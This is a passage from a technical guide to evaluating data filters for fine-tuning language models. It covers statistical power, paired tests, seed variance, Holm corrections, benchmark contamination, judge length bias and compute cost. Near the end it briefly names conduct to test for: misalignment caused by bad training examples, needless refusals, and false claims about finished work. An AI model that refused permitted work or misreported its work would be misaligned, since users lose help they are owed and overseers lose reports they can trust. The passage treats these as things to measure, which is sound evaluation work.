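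$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} = 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores, the standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 3.2 points. The two scores must therefore differ by about 6.2 points ($1.96 \times 3.16$) to be distinguishable at the 95% level.

If the true difference were exactly 6.2 points, the test would miss it half of the time, because noise would push the measured difference below that threshold. To detect a difference 80% of the time, the multiplier on the standard error must rise from 1.96 to 2.8, so the true difference must be about 9 points. Detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time would take about 4,400 questions.

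Paired tests do better with the same questions. Both models answer every question, and the developer looks only at those that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose the filtered model alone is right on 62 questions and the unfiltered model alone on 38. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

$$z = \frac{62-38}{\sqrt{62+38}} = 2.4$$

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 95% level. The scores differ by only 4.8 points, which would not have been significant for independent scores.

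Having each model answer every question several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness in single answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. Two models that score near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test with one answer per problem to tell them apart. Either pairing or averaging alone cuts this to about 8 points, and using both cuts it to between 2 and 4.

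Related test questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If ten questions concern one passage, a model that misreads it may fail them all. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates standard errors that treat each group of related questions as a unit. On one reading test, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors, which treat every question as independent.

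A non-significant result is weak evidence that a filter makes no difference. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two methods differed on 35 of 200 questions, with 18 in favour of one and 17 in favour of the other. The test could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. A developer who wants to show that a filter is harmless should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then check that the confidence interval excludes a loss that large.

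### Training seeds

A paired test shows whether two particular models differ, but not whether their data caused the difference, because two models trained on the same data with different random seeds also differ. The seed sets the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of some of the added parameters. Wang notes that a bad seed can ruin a run and produce a highly significant difference between two models trained with the same recipe.

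Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. The low-scoring model failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting failures caused part of the drop.

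They estimated how many runs per arm a comparison needs to detect a true difference $\Delta$ 90% of the time, when scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma = 4.4$, detecting a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 runs per arm, and detecting one of 3.2 points requires about 40. But this $\sigma$ is estimated from only three runs, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

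Other setups are much more stable. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), the standard deviation over three runs of one baseline was between 0.3 and 0.8 points on knowledge, mathematics and programming tests. A setup's stability can only be measured by training at least one arm several times, preferably before interpreting any other result.

Interactions need the most runs, because they combine noise from four arms. With $k$ runs per arm, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ for a main effect and $2\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ for the interaction, so measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many runs. If $\sigma$ is one point and each arm gets four runs, the margins of error are about 1 point for a main effect and 2 points for the interaction, before counting the noise from test questions. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) estimates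 that its setup would need 132 runs to resolve an interaction worth 1% of the baseline score.

### Many comparisons and threshold sweeps

Comparing three filtered arms with their baselines on eight benchmarks gives 24 comparisons. If the filters had no effect, about one of the 24 would be significant at the 95% level by chance. Benchmarks can also differ on which method is best, as Diddee and Ippolito found, so a developer who picks the benchmark after seeing the results can often find one that supports the conclusion they want.

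The simplest protection against false positives is to name one main comparison before training. For the rest, Holm's method sets a stricter standard. It sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first failure. For example, if four comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the first passes because it is below $0.05/4 = 0.0125$. The second fails because it is above $0.05/3 \approx 0.0167$, so the last two fail as well, even though 0.02 and 0.03 are both below 0.05. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies such corrections to every comparison a developer ran, including those left out of the final paper.

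Testing a filter at a single threshold shows little about the method. A sweep tests several thresholds and compares each filtered dataset with a random sample of the same size. *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describes such a test for length. Removing short examples, such as those under 1,024 tokens, made the dataset much smaller and lowered scores, especially in reasoning and mathematics.

Scores that rise and fall gradually across thresholds are more convincing than one high score between two low ones. The best threshold's lead will still be partly due to luck, so the developer should retrain the model at that threshold with new seeds and report results on benchmarks that were not used to choose it.

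### Contamination

A filter can appear to do harm because it removed test questions from the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates of test questions. They found duplicates of every problem in one programming benchmark, MBPP, and of at least 76% of the problems in another, CodeForces.

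Ordinary decontamination looks mainly for shared wording and misses most of these duplicates. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

The researchers then measured the effect on scores. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 clean examples, and again after replacing 500 of these with semantic duplicates of questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. The duplicates covered half of the benchmark, with four versions of each question. After ten epochs, the contaminated models led by these margins:

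| Model | Questions with duplicates | Other half of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

Deleting the duplicated questions from the test would not make the comparison fair, because scores also improved on the half that wasn't duplicated. For Olmo 3, part of the lead came from the clean model getting worse between the fifth and tenth epochs.

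Suppose the pool in the invented experiment contains four reworded versions of each of many test questions. The similarity filter keeps one of each four, while its random baseline keeps 2.7 on average. The model trained on the baseline data sees more reworded test questions, so it may score higher even if the filter produces a better model in general. A filter that favors tidy, exam-like questions could give the filtered model the advantage instead.

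The remedy is to remove contamination from the pool before creating any of the arms. Embeddings can find candidates, but a judge has to confirm them. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. A gain on the target benchmark but not on the control suggests contamination. This check can miss contamination, because in their experiments duplicates of MBPP problems also raised scores on HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

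### Judges and conduct

Many model judges score long answers higher, and filtering often changes the length of a model's answers. If a filter removes short responses, the student may write longer answers and win more comparisons without being more helpful. Developers should report the average answer length for each arm and use a win rate that adjusts for length. They can also check whether one arm still wins more often when the paired answers are of similar length. Kirouane and Petrocheilos rejected any measure of conduct that tracked answer length. They gave up on measuring repetitive loops directly because every measure they tried was largely a measure of length.

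The question format can mislead in the same way. All 12 of their fine-tuned models seemed to lose about 3 points of common-sense ability, but when the researchers restricted the answer format for the same questions, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Reporting how often each model gives no readable answer makes such cases easier to spot.

Ability tests would also have missed the misalignment that bad examples can cause, and the refusals that Kovalenko and Redchych traced to public data. The experiment should therefore also test conduct, such as harmful answers, needless refusals and false claims about finished work. These results vary between seeds as well. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on one dataset had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

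*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests first comparing two sets of answers from the same model, since any difference between them must be noise. Measuring rare behaviour requires large samples. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### The cost of filtering

A filter saves training compute only if the developer also trains for fewer updates. At three epochs, the full pool requires 180,000 example passes and the set with both filters requires 102,000, a saving of 78,000. If the number of updates stays the same, the filter saves no training compute and is worth using only if it improves the model.

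Scoring examples by their gradients can take more compute than it saves. According to Nayak and colleagues, the gradient method LESS needs a forward and a backward pass over the whole pool, roughly the compute of one training epoch. It also averages over several checkpoints of a model. With four checkpoints, scoring 60,000 examples would take about 240,000 forward-and-backward passes, more than training on the full pool for three epochs.

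The experiment itself also takes a lot of compute. Training on seven datasets at three learning rates takes 21 runs, and four more seeds for each dataset at its best learning rate bring the total to 49. A developer who only has to choose between using both filters and using neither needs just three datasets: the full pool, the filtered set and its random baseline. The same procedure would then take 21 runs.

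### A reporting checklist

A report on a filtering experiment should give:

- the number of examples and tokens in each arm, and the order in which the filters ran
- the text that each filter compared, its threshold and the other thresholds tried
- results for the unfiltered pool and for several random subsets of each filtered size
- epochs, updates and learning rate for every arm, and how the developer chose them
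- the number of training seeds and the score from each one
- the number of test questions, with confidence intervals for paired differences
- the main comparison chosen in advance, and a count of all the others
- how the developer searched for reworded test questions, and results on a control benchmark
- answer length, unreadable answers and conduct, alongside ability
- the computing cost of the filter and of the training it saved
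- a sample of the examples that each filter removed
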